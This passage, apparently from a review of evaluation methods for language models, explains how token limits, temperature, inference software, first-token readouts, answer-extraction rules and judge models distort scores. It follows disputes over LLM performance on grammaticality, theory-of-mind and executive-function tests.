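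Correcting a score afterward is riskier than rerunning the test. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) compares models by score and energy use, and recalculates the scores using only finished answers. If unfinished answers always count as wrong, this is the same as dividing the score by the share of answers that finished. After the recalculation, several models in reasoning mode joined the group with the best trade-off between score and energy. But in Verma's run with 256 tokens, the same division gives $51.55/0.408 \approx 126$ per cent, because some unfinished answers had already counted as correct. Even when all unfinished answers count as wrong, problems that need long answers are probably harder than the rest, so leaving them out inflates the score.

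The token limit matters more in reasoning mode because the model writes out its intermediate steps before its answer. When Verma turned this mode on and kept the limit at 256 tokens, Qwen3-8B used all of them on reasoning, never began its final answer, and scored 8.4 per cent. Without reasoning, it had scored about 52 per cent at the same limit. A researcher could mistake this drop for evidence that reasoning makes the model worse at mathematics. A dispute about the Tower of Hanoi puzzle also involves length limits.

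Even a generous token limit cuts off some outputs. Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, gave five open reasoning models a multiple-choice exam with a limit of 4,096 tokens. Between 2.8 and 6.8 per cent of the outputs were cut off before the model finished reasoning, mainly because it had started repeating itself. A higher limit would probably not help a model that is stuck in a loop, so counting this failure against the model is fairer than counting one caused by an eight-token limit.

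When researchers don't set a limit on output length, the program's default applies. Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026), in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, list the defaults of several popular programs. vLLM stops after 16 tokens, the Hugging Face tools stop after 20, and Ollama has no limit. A rating from 1 to 5 fits in 16 tokens, but an explanation of where Anna will look for her keys may not.

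### Temperature and repeated attempts

Temperature has a predictable effect on questionnaire scores. If $p_i$ is the probability of rating $i$ at a temperature of 1, the probability at temperature $T$ is proportional to $p_i^{1/T}$. For the invented distribution over the ratings 1 to 5 (0.05, 0.10, 0.25, 0.40 and 0.20), the average rating would be:

| Temperature | Average rating | Average for the mirror-image distribution |
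|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 3.82 | 2.18 |
| 1 | 3.60 | 2.40 |
| 2 | 3.36 | 2.64 |

A model's average ratings for extraversion and neuroticism both move toward the midpoint of the scale as the temperature rises. A model that rates itself high on extraversion and low on neuroticism would seem to become less extraverted and more neurotic, although the model itself hasn't changed. Very high temperatures also make words that aren't ratings more likely, so more answers become unusable.

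*Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers gave several chat models the 60 items of the BFI-2, a revision of the Big Five Inventory, at 21 temperatures from 0 to 2, and fitted a line relating each trait score to temperature. In the subtitle they call the expression of the traits "temperature-dependent", but they caution that the fitted lines measure association and do not establish a cause or a psychological meaning. The arithmetic above supports this caution. To show that temperature has a further effect, a researcher would have to find a shift larger than the formula predicts from the model's probabilities at one temperature.

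Other researchers test models under several settings. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) gave the Big Five Inventory to 12 open models under three system prompts and three temperatures, with three runs of each combination, or 27 answers per item. This design can show how much the settings matter if the researchers report results for each setting as well as the average.

Researchers who use repeated sampling to test for a capacity must decide how many attempts to give the model. Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, asked models to find counterexamples to 201 false mathematical statements and used a program to check them. Qwen3-4B succeeded on 30 per cent when it gave its most probable answer. Given eight attempts at a temperature of 0.7, it succeeded at least once on 49 per cent. Guessing rarely produces a valid counterexample,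 so the higher figure is evidence of what the model can do. But in a false-belief test with two options, a model guessing at random would get at least one of eight attempts right with probability $1 - 0.5^8 \approx 0.996$.

### Why temperature zero can give different answers

Even at a temperature of zero, the same prompt doesn't always give the same answer, because the probabilities can vary slightly. This happens partly because computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. For example, a computer that keeps three digits would round 100 plus 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 would still give 100. If it added the two 0.4s first, it would get 0.8, and 100 plus 0.8 rounds to 101.

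*The Token Not Taken* (2026) credits researchers at the company Thinking Machines Lab with explaining why the order of the additions, and so the rounding, can change from one run to the next. Servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the order of the additions can depend on the batch's size. Running the same batch again can give the same result, but a user of a commercial service doesn't choose which other requests arrive at the same time.

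The differences are tiny, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that they affect the answer only when two tokens are almost equally probable. But once one token changes, the model continues from different text, so the rest of the answer may change too. Verma ran one prompt alone and in several batches. In a batch of eight identical prompts, the output differed from the others starting at token 58, while in batches of 32 and 128 it matched. When Verma repeated the experiment, Qwen3-8B gave the same output every time. So batch size can change an answer, but this experiment doesn't show how often.

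A questionnaire that asks for a single rating is fairly safe because only one token can flip, whereas a model that reasons for 2,000 tokens before answering has 2,000 opportunities for a near-tie. A first-token readout avoids flips but is still affected by the small changes in probability. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that these changes also matter at temperatures above zero, where the program draws tokens according to their probabilities.

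In *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025), ChatGPT rated research on a four-point scale, and identical requests sometimes produced different probabilities. One reply gave a probability of 90 per cent to a rating of 3 and 10 per cent to a rating of 4, for a weighted average of 3.10. Another gave 82 and 18 per cent, for an average of 3.18. These two replies differed slightly in formatting, but the probabilities sometimes differed even when the replies were the same. The difference of 0.08 is small compared with the shifts of half a point or more that Schwager and colleagues found when they changed supposedly irrelevant parts of the prompt.

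### Inference software

An *inference engine* is a program that loads a model's weights and generates text from them. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) counted 200 such programs. They compared five engines with a reference program, Hugging Face's transformers library, using five open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. They set the temperature to zero, processed one request at a time, and kept the prompts, weights and hardware the same.

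The largest gap was in the GSM8K scores of DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. It scored between 78.2 and 78.5 per cent with the reference program and three of the engines, 73.5 per cent with LMDeploy, and 61.9 per cent with Ollama.

Pape and colleagues traced most of Ollama's deficit to two hidden defaults. Ollama added an extra start-of-text marker to the prompt, and removing it raised the score by 7.4 points. It also applied a *repetition penalty*, which makes tokens that have already appeared less likely. Turning off the penalty raised the score by 11.7 points, presumably because mathematical arguments have to repeat numbers. In a questionnaire where earlier answers stay in the conversation, the penalty could make a model less likely to give the same rating twice, depending on how much of the conversation it covers.

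Some differences remained after the researchers removed such defaults, because engines use different shortcuts to save time. Switching off one of these shortcuts changed the DeepSeek model's score on 198 difficult science questions by up to 3.5 points, or seven questions. None of the shortcuts consistently raised or lowered the score.

Most comparisons between models still have some value despite these results. Qwen3-4B's GSM8K scores stayed within 0.4 of a point across all six programs, and the order of the models stayed the same in 19 of 20 combinations of engine and test. But average scores hide changes in individual answers. On GSM8K, 27 per cent of the DeepSeek model's answers differed between Ollama and the reference program, while its scores differed by 16.6 points.

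Verma found a similar pattern within one engine. Switching between two implementations of *attention*, the operation that lets a model relate one token to others, changed the text of the answer to about half of 256 mathematics problems. Repeating a run without switching changed under 1 per cent of the answers. With a 512-token limit, the two implementations scored 90.2 and 92.6 per cent, a difference of six problems. The wording of an answer can therefore change a great deal while its correctness mostly stays the same. Such changes could still affect a test that scores the wording, for instance by counting sociable words in a model's replies as a sign of extraversion.

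Masoudian and colleagues included tests of social bias, which resemble trait questionnaires more than mathematics tests do. In their version of one such test, StereoSet, a model chooses between a stereotyped sentence, one that contradicts the stereotype, and an irrelevant one. They ran three models in five ways, varying the software and its settings. These changes altered up to 48 per cent of Llama-3.2-1B's item results on StereoSet, but no more than 5 per cent of Qwen2.5-1.5B's. Even at temperature zero, Llama's scores on the bias tests moved by 0.037 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, about three times as much as its scores on factual tests. All three models have between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, so the figures may not hold for larger ones.

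Readers often cannot check which engine produced a score. Pape and colleagues used a language model to search papers from leading machine-learning conferences between 2023 and 2025, and found 9,018 in which researchers had run models themselves. Of the 2,257 papers that came without code, only 36 per cent named the engine.

### First-token readout and written answers

A first-token readout works only if the model's reply would begin with one of the option symbols. A reply such as "My answer is C" begins with "My".

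*My Answer is C* (2024) made the mismatch between first-token readouts and the full text of models' answers well known. It compared the two for chat models answering multiple-choice questions and concluded that the readout "heavily misrepresents" the text, especially when a sensitive topic makes refusal likely. The readout was also more sensitive to prompt format and more biased toward particular options.

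Its models are now old, but later work has reached similar conclusions. In *Look at the Text* (2024), written answers stayed more stable than first-token answers when researchers altered the questions. The exception was a Mistral model, whose written and first-token answers matched and were about equally stable.

Verma tested newer models on MMLU, a four-option exam covering many academic subjects. Qwen3-14B scored between 75 and 77 per cent when it wrote out its answers. It scored 21.1 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, when its answers were taken from the probabilities at the first position of its reply in a chat template. The gap between the two methods was 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and only 1.6 for Mistral-7B. Qwen scored 75.8 per cent under a different probability method, which used a plain prompt with five worked examples and no chat template. So probabilities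 can be a good substitute for written answers if they are taken at the position where the model gives its answer, which researchers have to check for each model.

*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) distinguishes two ways that reading an answer from the first token can go wrong. In *misalignment*, the reply begins with something other than an option. In *misinterpretation*, it begins with a token that looks like an option but means something else. On a questionnaire with options labeled A to E, the reply "A chatbot has no personality" would count as option A.

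The paper's remedy is *prefilling*, in which the researcher writes the start of the model's reply. *Survey Response Generation* (2025), which compares ways of getting models to predict people's survey answers, uses the prefix "My answer is" and also describes a version that restricts the model to tokens from the list of options. Both methods make the first scored token more likely to be an option, but they also make refusals harder to see. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) gives an example of a refusal, "As an AI model I cannot...", whose first token is "As". A researcher who sees that token knows something is wrong, but after "My answer is" the same model may well produce a letter. On a personality questionnaire, prefilling is therefore another way of forcing a choice.

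Even a perfect readout of a model's probabilities can disagree with its written answer if the program samples that answer. *Agree to Disagree?* (2025) calculates the minimum rate of disagreement in tests of whether models use the right pronouns for people. This rate depends on how strongly one token dominates. In the invented distribution, a single sampled answer will differ from the most probable rating 60 per cent of the time, although neither method is faulty. The problem is much smaller in the commonsense study, where most models put nearly all their probability on either "yes" or "no".

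### Rules for finding the answer

If the model writes out its answer, a program has to find it. Verma saved Qwen3-8B's responses to the GSM8K problems and scored the same saved text with three rules:

| Rule | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Take the last number in the response | 90.37 |
| Take the number after the marker "####" | 87.87 |
| Look for phrases such as "the answer is" or a final equals sign, then fall back on the last number | 54.59 |

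The third rule did worst because it often picked up a number from the middle of the calculation. All three rules sound reasonable, so a researcher who picked one without checking could have reported that the model solved nine problems in ten or barely more than half, depending on the rule.

Jo and colleagues found that the answer-extraction rule can also change which model ranks first. They applied five rules to the outputs of five reasoning models. With a strict search for phrases such as "answer is X", Qwen3-8B beat the larger Qwen3 models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters. With a broader list of phrases, the 14-billion-parameter model came first.

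Jo and colleagues instead send the model its own reasoning followed by "Answer:" and let it state a short final answer. Compared with the best rule for each model, this raised scores by 1.2 to 5.0 points and put the three Qwen models in order of size. The order isn't independent evidence that the method is right, since larger models don't have to score higher. Better evidence comes from the 300 outputs they read on which the two methods disagreed. In these, the second request matched the answer in the reasoning far more often than the rules did. But the method adds a step to the harness, and they acknowledge that the new answer sometimes differs from one the model had already stated.

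An extraction rule that suits one model and not another can produce a false difference between them. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) studied models before and after reinforcement learning, in which they were rewarded for correct answers to mathematics problems. Researchers often credit this training with improving exam scores in other subjects too. Many scoring programs look for the answer inside a typeset box, a convention from mathematics tests, and the trained models used the box more often than the originals.

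Lyu scored the same outputs with public extraction programs and with one that accepted an answer in the box or in ordinary text. For four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters, the average gain was 22.5 points with the public programs and 4.0 with Lyu's, so 82 per cent of the reported improvement came from a change of format. When other language models, rather than Lyu's program, read the responses, the figure was 77 per cent. For a pair of 32-billion-parameter models trained with a different method, almost none of the gain came from format.

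The same could happen in psychology. If a new chatbot passes a false-belief test that its predecessor failed, it may be better at tracking beliefs, or it may have learned to put its answer where the scoring program searches for it. Rescoring both models' saved answers with a second rule would help distinguish these explanations without running either model again.

Loose rules can be as misleading as strict ones. Zouak and colleagues also asked their models whether true theorems were true, and counted a response as correct only if it gave a definite answer. They report that a more permissive rule substantially inflated the models' scores before training.

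### A model as judge

A researcher can ask another language model whether an answer is correct instead of writing a better rule. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) used this method to test whether models are as sensitive to prompt templates as earlier studies reported. They ran seven models (four open models and three commercial ones from OpenAI and Google) on six tests with 12 templates each. The templates differed in wording, in whether they labeled the options with letters or numbers, and in how they asked for a reply.

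For the three multiple-choice tests, the conventional method was *log-likelihood scoring*, which compares the probabilities the model gives to the answer options. For two of the other tests, it was a set of rules for extracting and comparing answers. The judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, received the question, the correct answer and the model's written response, and decided whether the response matched.

The researchers first measured how much each model's accuracy varied across templates. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under log-likelihood scoring ranged from 25 to 90 per cent, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point.

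They then measured whether different templates ranked the models in the same order, using Spearman's rank correlation,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_k d_k^2}{K(K^2-1)}$$

where $K$ is the number of models and $d_k$ is the difference between model $k$'s ranks under two templates. If the order is the same, $\rho$ is 1. If it is reversed, $\rho$ is −1. With four models, a single swap of two neighbors gives $1 - 12/60 = 0.8$. Averaged over all pairs of templates, the correlations were:

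| Test | Conventional scoring | Judge, same models | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | not tested |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SimpleQA | not available | not available | 0.81 |

For the first three tests, conventional scoring covered only the four open models, so the second column gives the fair comparison. In that column, agreement rose on every test but remained only moderate on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. The figures for all seven models are much higher, partly because the added models are clearly stronger. On ARC-Challenge, the three commercial models scored 94 to 96 per cent and the open ones 83 to 90 per cent, so changing the template is unlikely to make the two groups' scores overlap.

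Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported prompt sensitivity is an artifact of scoring. The results support this for the average accuracy of these models, but on the multiple-choice tests the experiment changed two things at once. It scored written answers instead of probabilities, and it used a judge instead of a formula. The result for MATH suggests that a judge is not always necessary, because rules that could recognise equivalent mathematical expressions did just as well. On the other tests, some of the improvement may come from reading what the model wrote.

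The study also assumes that the judge is right, and the researchers checked this in two ways. On ARC-Challenge, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge gave nearly the same results as using Gemini. Gemini was both the judge and one of the models under test, but it gave itself a slightly lower score than GPT-4o-mini gave it. People then read 600 answers from each test (one model's responses to 50 questions under all 12 templates), and their majority verdicts closely matched the judge's.

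The human verdicts also show that the template can change whether a model answers a question correctly. Across all six tests, 73 per cent of the questions got the same verdict under every template, and on GPQA Diamond 48 per cent did. A model's total score can stay steady while its answers to particular questions change, which matters for a false-belief test with only a few stories.

Hua and colleagues set the temperature to zero "to ensure deterministic outputs", but this setting makes outputs only approximately deterministic. The remaining variation probably made little difference, though the example shows that a study of one auxiliary assumption still depends on others.

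### Ratings without an answer key

The results of Hua and colleagues raise a doubt about the questionnaire experiments that used first-token readouts, including the one by Schwager and colleagues. Some of the shifts those experiments measured might be smaller in written answers. Testing this would require repeating the experiments with written answers. But the judge in Hua and colleagues' study was given the correct answer, whereas a judge of a personality interview has to decide how extraverted a reply is without one, which requires assumptions about what extraversion looks like in a chatbot.

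If the model has been asked for a rating, the judge or extraction rule only has to find the rating that the model stated. A researcher can check the extracted ratings without knowing the model's true extraversion, by reading a few hundred replies and comparing the ratings she finds with the program's. This tests the extraction separately from the theory of personality.

A researcher who gives a model a personality test has a stronger reason to check how answers are extracted than one who gives it an exam. Suppose a model answers each of the five positively keyed extraversion items with "On a scale from 1 to 5, I would say 4" and each of the three reverse-keyed items with "On a scale from 1 to 5, I would say 2". Its score should be 4.0. A rule that takes the first digit in the reply records a 1 every time, and the score is 2.5, the same as for a model that rates every item 1. If the replies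 are "4 out of 5" and "2 out of 5", a rule that takes the last digit records a 5 every time, and the score is 3.5. On a mathematics test, a mistake like this would probably produce a score near zero, and someone would look for the bug. On the personality test, the model scores as mildly introverted or mildly extraverted, and neither result looks wrong.

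## Disputed failures on tests of grammar, theory of mind, analogy and planning

A wrong personality score can look ordinary, but people tend to notice a low score on a test of grammar or reasoning, and they often dispute it. One group of researchers concludes that a model lacks a capacity, and another replies that something else made it fail, such as the form of the question. This reply is a Lakatosian defence because it blames an auxiliary assumption to protect the claim that the model has the capacity. Its value depends on whether anyone has tested that assumption separately.

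### Task demands and auxiliary oversight

Developmental psychologists have long had the same dispute about young children, who may have an ability but fail a test of it because they misunderstand the question or can't hold back the obvious response. Hu and Frank applied this idea to language models and predicted that if task demands hide an ability, they should hide more of it in weak models than in strong ones. The gap in scores between a demanding version of a test and a simpler one should therefore shrink as models grow. Without a prediction like this, any failure could be blamed on task demands.

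In March 2024 Hu and Frank tested 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, including Llama 2 and Mistral. These were *base models*, which have not had the extra training that turns a model into a chatbot. On reasoning tests, Hu and Frank compared writing an answer with choosing one. In one puzzle, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, the chair costs $10 more than the coat, and the model must find the price of the coat. The tempting answer is $3, but the right one is $1.50. The demanding version required the model to write the right answer, while the simpler version only required it to give "$1.50" a higher probability than the tempting answer.

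One study compared two ways of testing a language model's grammar. In the first, researchers showed the model two sentences and asked for the number of the more grammatical one. The second, simpler method checked whether the model gave "Rachelle had bought that chair" a higher probability than "Rachelle had bought that chairs".

They called the difference between the two methods the *demand gap*. Where answers were right or wrong, they measured it in log odds:

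$$\text{gap} = \ln\frac{p_s}{1-p_s} - \ln\frac{p_d}{1-p_d}$$

Here $p_s$ is the accuracy with the simpler method and $p_d$ the accuracy with the demanding one. If a small model scores 80 per cent with the simpler method and 50 per cent with the demanding one, the gap is 1.39. If a large model scores 90 and 80 per cent, the gap is 0.81. The gap shrank significantly with model size on analogies, word prediction and grammar, but not on puzzles like the one about the coat, where the larger models strongly preferred the tempting answer. Hu and Frank also tested one model, OLMo 7B, at ten points during its training, and found that the simpler method detected the ability earlier on analogies and word prediction.

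Guessing could produce part of this pattern. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share $a$ of the questions and guesses between two options on the rest. It writes the right answer with probability $a$ and chooses it from the options with probability $(1+a)/2$, so the gap in log-odds is $\ln\frac{1+a}{a}$. The gap is 2.4 when $a$ is 0.1 and only 0.75 when $a$ is 0.9, even though the model shows everything it knows in both formats. The two language tests don't have this problem, because a guesser scores 50 per cent by either method in the grammar test and word prediction had no options to guess from. Word prediction also gave much stronger statistical evidence than grammar, where the result only just reached significance.

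*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) uses the term *auxiliary oversight* for the tendency to treat every failure on a test of some competence as proof that the competence is missing. The paper defines performance as how closely a system's behavior meets the standard of success on a task, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who knows the material may fail an exam because she is anxious, and one who doesn't may pass by cheating. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers check whether language models pass tests without the competence being tested, but seldom check whether they fail despite having it.

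The qualifier "under ideal conditions" could make a claim of competence irrefutable, because a defender can always say that conditions were not ideal. Their account of task demands limits this defence. A demand is genuine only if it makes performance worse, and auxiliary only if it is conceptually independent of the capacity being tested. A researcher can check the first condition by experiment, but the second depends on how she defines the capacity, and most of the disputes are about the second.

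A model may also fail for two reasons unrelated to how the task is worded. First, it may not be able to do enough computation before it answers. Huginn, an experimental model that refines its internal state in repeated steps, was told that somebody putting glow sticks in jars needed larger jars, and had to say what was too big. It favored "jars" after a few steps and "glow sticks" after more. Second, one mechanism in the model may interfere with another. Small networks trained on modular arithmetic (sums that wrap around, as on a clock) can learn a general method and still get new sums wrong because answers they memorised earlier interfere with it.

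The linguist Roni Katzir argues that a language model's behavior directly reflects its competence, so it cannot have more competence than it displays. A person who stumbles over a complicated sentence may recover if she has longer to think, but for a language model, he wrote in 2023, "further time and resources are of no use". Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, disagree. They suggest treating the probabilities a model gives to strings of words as its competence, and what it does when prompted as its performance. Katzir's claim about time now looks mistaken, since models often fail a problem when they answer at once but solve it after writing out intermediate steps.

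### Working memory and executive function

*A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, April 2025) tested six open models on classic laboratory tasks and recorded both their written answers and their probabilities. The models, all from 2024, were a smaller and a larger one from each of the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 families. Each prompt had 30 versions.

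In the *digit span* task, the respondent repeats a list of digits. People manage about seven in the original order and five in reverse. Psychologists treat the reverse version as a measure of working memory because it requires changing the information as well as storing it. The language models' answers were nearly all correct in the original order, even with lists of 50 digits, but most of the models managed only 11 to 20 in reverse.

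For these lists de Langis and colleagues also calculated the *perplexity* of the correct sequence,

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to the $i$-th of $n$ tokens. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 0.5 has a perplexity of 2, and a certain and correct model has a perplexity of 1. Qwen2-7B was equally accurate on reversed lists of 15, 20 and 30 digits, but its perplexity was worse at 30. The written answers alone would have missed this difference.

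The models did worst on *executive function*, the control of attention and action. In the *flanker* task, the respondent reacts to the middle letter of a string and ignores its neighbors. The models were almost perfect when the neighbors were letters with the same response as the middle one. When the neighbors had the other response, as in "BBCBB", the models' accuracy was roughly 40 to 60 per cent, against 93 to 96 per cent in people. With only two possible responses, that is close to guessing. Conflicting neighbors also tended to lower the probability a model gave the correct letter, even when it answered correctly.

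The failure could still be due to other false auxiliary assumptions. The researchers suggest that the models may have trouble with the idea of a center. Tokenization could also be the cause, since a model may receive "BBCBB" in chunks rather than as five letters. Asking a model to name the middle letter, with no rule about how to respond, would test both suggestions. Until someone runs that test, weak inhibition is one of several possible explanations.

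In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, the respondent must work out a hidden sorting rule from feedback, and the rule changes without warning. People get 70 to 80 per cent right, while the models got between 27 and 44 per cent. The researchers deliberately prevented the models from reasoning in writing because the human versions of these tasks call for quick responses. This restriction is a fair match if the construct being tested is automatic control, but a computational bottleneck if it is the ability to adapt by any means.

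The wording of the prompt also affected which model scored higher. When Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B differed by at least 10 points under one prompt, there was a 16 per cent chance that another prompt would put the lower-scoring model ahead by at least as much.

### Judging whether a sentence is grammatical

A model that has learned the rules of English should be able to recognise sentences that break them. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, tested this with 80 sentences, half of them ungrammatical, covering eight grammatical phenomena. One ungrammatical sentence lacks a verb that its nested clauses need. The researchers asked each model "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" ten times per sentence.

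| Model and date of test | Correct (%) | "Yes" to grammatical sentences (%) | "Yes" to ungrammatical sentences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002, November 2022 | 59.0 | 69.0 | 51.0 |
| text-davinci-003, January 2023 | 55.6 | 94.7 | 83.5 |
| ChatGPT, February 2023 | 57.0 | 82.0 | 68.0 |

The last two columns follow from the accuracy and the overall share of "yes" answers that the paper reports. Text-davinci-003 did very well on the grammatical sentences, but it also accepted most of the ungrammatical ones, which Dentella and colleagues called a yes-response bias. The 80 people who judged the same sentences did about as well as the models on the grammatical ones and far better on the ungrammatical ones.

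The models also changed their answers when the question was repeated. Dentella and colleagues counted this heavily against the models, because a program doesn't get tired or distracted. But a program that samples from a fixed distribution over "yes" and "no" will change its answer too, so instability under default settings could come from decoding. To check whether instability explained the low accuracy, they took each model's more frequent answer to every sentence. The pattern hardly changed, except that the share of "yes" answers rose from 75 to 85 per cent, which means random variation had been hiding some of the bias.

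They expected critics to say that the models had misunderstood the task, and offered two replies. The first was that the models had not returned error messages, as they do when they can't carry out a request. This is weak, since a model that misreads a question will usually answer according to that misreading. The second, which is better, was that if critics can reject any test that works for people as unsuitable for models, the claim that models have human-like language can't be falsified.

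A critic can meet that argument by naming a specific fault and testing it. Hu and Levy had done some of this earlier in 2023. They called a question about language a *metalinguistic prompt*. To answer one, a model must have the relevant knowledge and be able to report it. For example, a researcher can compare the probabilities the model assigns to "are" and "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", or quote the same words and ask the model which word is most likely to come next. A model that reported its own predictions perfectly would give the same probabilities both times.

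Hu and Levy tested six models, from a Flan-T5 with 80 million parameters to text-davinci-003, with three kinds of metalinguistic prompt, which ask a model about language. Measuring the models' probabilities directly nearly always worked at least as well as prompting, and the two methods agreed less the further a task was from predicting the next word. There were exceptions. For example, the davinci models did relatively well at choosing plausible words with one kind of prompt. Hu and Levy concluded that failure on a metalinguistic prompt is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

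Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, then applied the method to Dentella and colleagues' sentences. They paired each sentence with one that differed only in the grammatical feature being tested, making a *minimal pair*, and checked which of the two the model assigned a higher probability. The pairing is necessary because a sentence's probability also depends on its length and on how common its words are, so a long grammatical sentence about an ancient manuscript is less probable than "I eated an apple".

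On these pairs, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 had perfect or near-perfect scores for every phenomenon except center embedding, where clauses sit inside other clauses. People also scored below chance on center embedding, with 47.1 per cent correct. Hu and colleagues measured each sentence's *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of its probability. The lower a sentence's surprisal relative to its partner's, the more people accepted it (correlations of −0.74 and −0.67 for the two models). These correlations are better support than a high score alone, because nobody designed the sentences to produce them.

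In *Reply to Hu et al* (2024), Leivada, Günther and Dentella objected that comparing minimal pairs replaces an absolute judgment about one sentence with a relative judgment about two. The objection is reasonable, because a model can get every pair right even when no single cut-off separates the grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical ones. For example, if a model gives two grammatical sentences surprisals of 40 and 60, and their ungrammatical partners 45 and 66, it gets both pairs right, but any cut-off that accepts the sentence at 60 also accepts the ungrammatical one at 45. A person can reject a sentence without seeing a better one. The minimal pairs therefore show that the models distinguish the two forms, but not that they can tell whether a given sentence is grammatical.

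Hu and colleagues also found that people taking the original test had pressed C for correct or N for not correct, whereas the models had answered freely. When the researchers reran four models with the prompt that people had seen, the bias toward accepting sentences disappeared in all except text-davinci-002. The two davinci models still scored near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than the human participants.

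Changing the prompt had replaced the word "yes" with a letter, which may explain why the bias went away. If text-davinci-003 had been inclined to accept sentences, rather than to say "yes", it should have kept accepting them when the answer was "C". *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) points out that an ordinary yes/no question mixes the verdict, the word that expresses it and the position of that word among the options. Its experiments, on 20 moral dilemmas with ten leading models, found that the largest apparent biases came almost entirely from the word or its position, not the verdict.

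The answer key was also an auxiliary assumption, and it was doubtful for some items. Dentella and colleagues had marked "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but 43 per cent of their participants accepted it. In other items the researchers marked "themselves" as wrong when it referred to one person, although some speakers use it that way.

Models from 2022 and early 2023 were poor at reporting whether a sentence is grammatical, even with the prompt people saw. That part of the original finding stands, but the inference that the models were insensitive to grammar did not hold up. Later models closed most of the gap on the same test. *Language in vivo vs. in silico* reports that the GPT-4 version of ChatGPT answered 80.3 per cent correctly, compared with 76.1 per cent for people. It was still less accurate than people on ungrammatical sentences, but more accurate on grammatical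 ones.

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that current models are still strongly biased, some toward "yes" and some toward "no". It therefore measures a model's accuracy separately on questions where the answer is yes and questions where it is no, and uses the lower of the two for comparisons, because the average can look respectable even when one is near perfect and the other near zero. Researchers have also begun to choose formats that suit the models. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) asked for one-word answers because earlier work had shown that models did better that way.

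Leivada and Günther, who took part in both rounds of this dispute, have since helped give models a harder test. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) reports how 25 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, interpreted sentences with "if". In one item, Mary has said that Paul will get €50 if he mows the lawn, and the lawn has not been mowed. The question is whether Paul got the money, based on what Mary says. People usually take "if" to mean "only if" and answer no. Logically, the answer is open, since Paul might have earned the money another way. The researchers conclude that models handle the logic accurately but don't capture the further inferences people make.

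The scoring rule here marks a model wrong for replying that the answer can't be determined, although that reply is logically correct. This is reasonable for a test of whether models interpret sentences as people do, but it would be a mistake to report the same score as a failure of reasoning.

### False beliefs and faux pas

A model that tracks beliefs should change its prediction when a story changes what a character can see. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, tested this on text-davinci-003, which had done well on the standard stories. In one story, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", so a character who has only read the label should expect chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent so that the character could see the popcorn, but the model still predicted that she would believe the label. Ullman argued that failures like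 this should outweigh a high average score.

Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-container story a little at a time, so that each version tested one explanation of the models' failure. The models often failed because they did not infer that someone who sees a transparent container recognises what is in it. Pi and colleagues concluded that models do more than match patterns but fall short of robust human-like theory of mind.

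It isn't clear whether this finding excuses the models' failures. A model could lack the fact that light passes through clear plastic and still understand minds, because that fact is about materials. But the inference from "she sees it" to "she knows it" is arguably part of theory of mind. Under Millière and Rathkopf's requirement of conceptual independence, only the missing fact about plastic would count as an auxiliary problem.

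Kosinski, who had reported the early successes, used a stricter test in *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024). A model solved a task only if it answered all eight versions of the story correctly, including controls in which the character's belief is true. Text-davinci-003 solved 20 per cent of the tasks, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75 per cent. Someone guessing between two answers would get all eight right less than once in 250 attempts. Even a respondent that got each version right 96.5 per cent of the time, independently, would solve only about 75 per cent of the tasks. GPT-4's result is therefore consistent with occasional failures but not with simply repeating the familiar answer.

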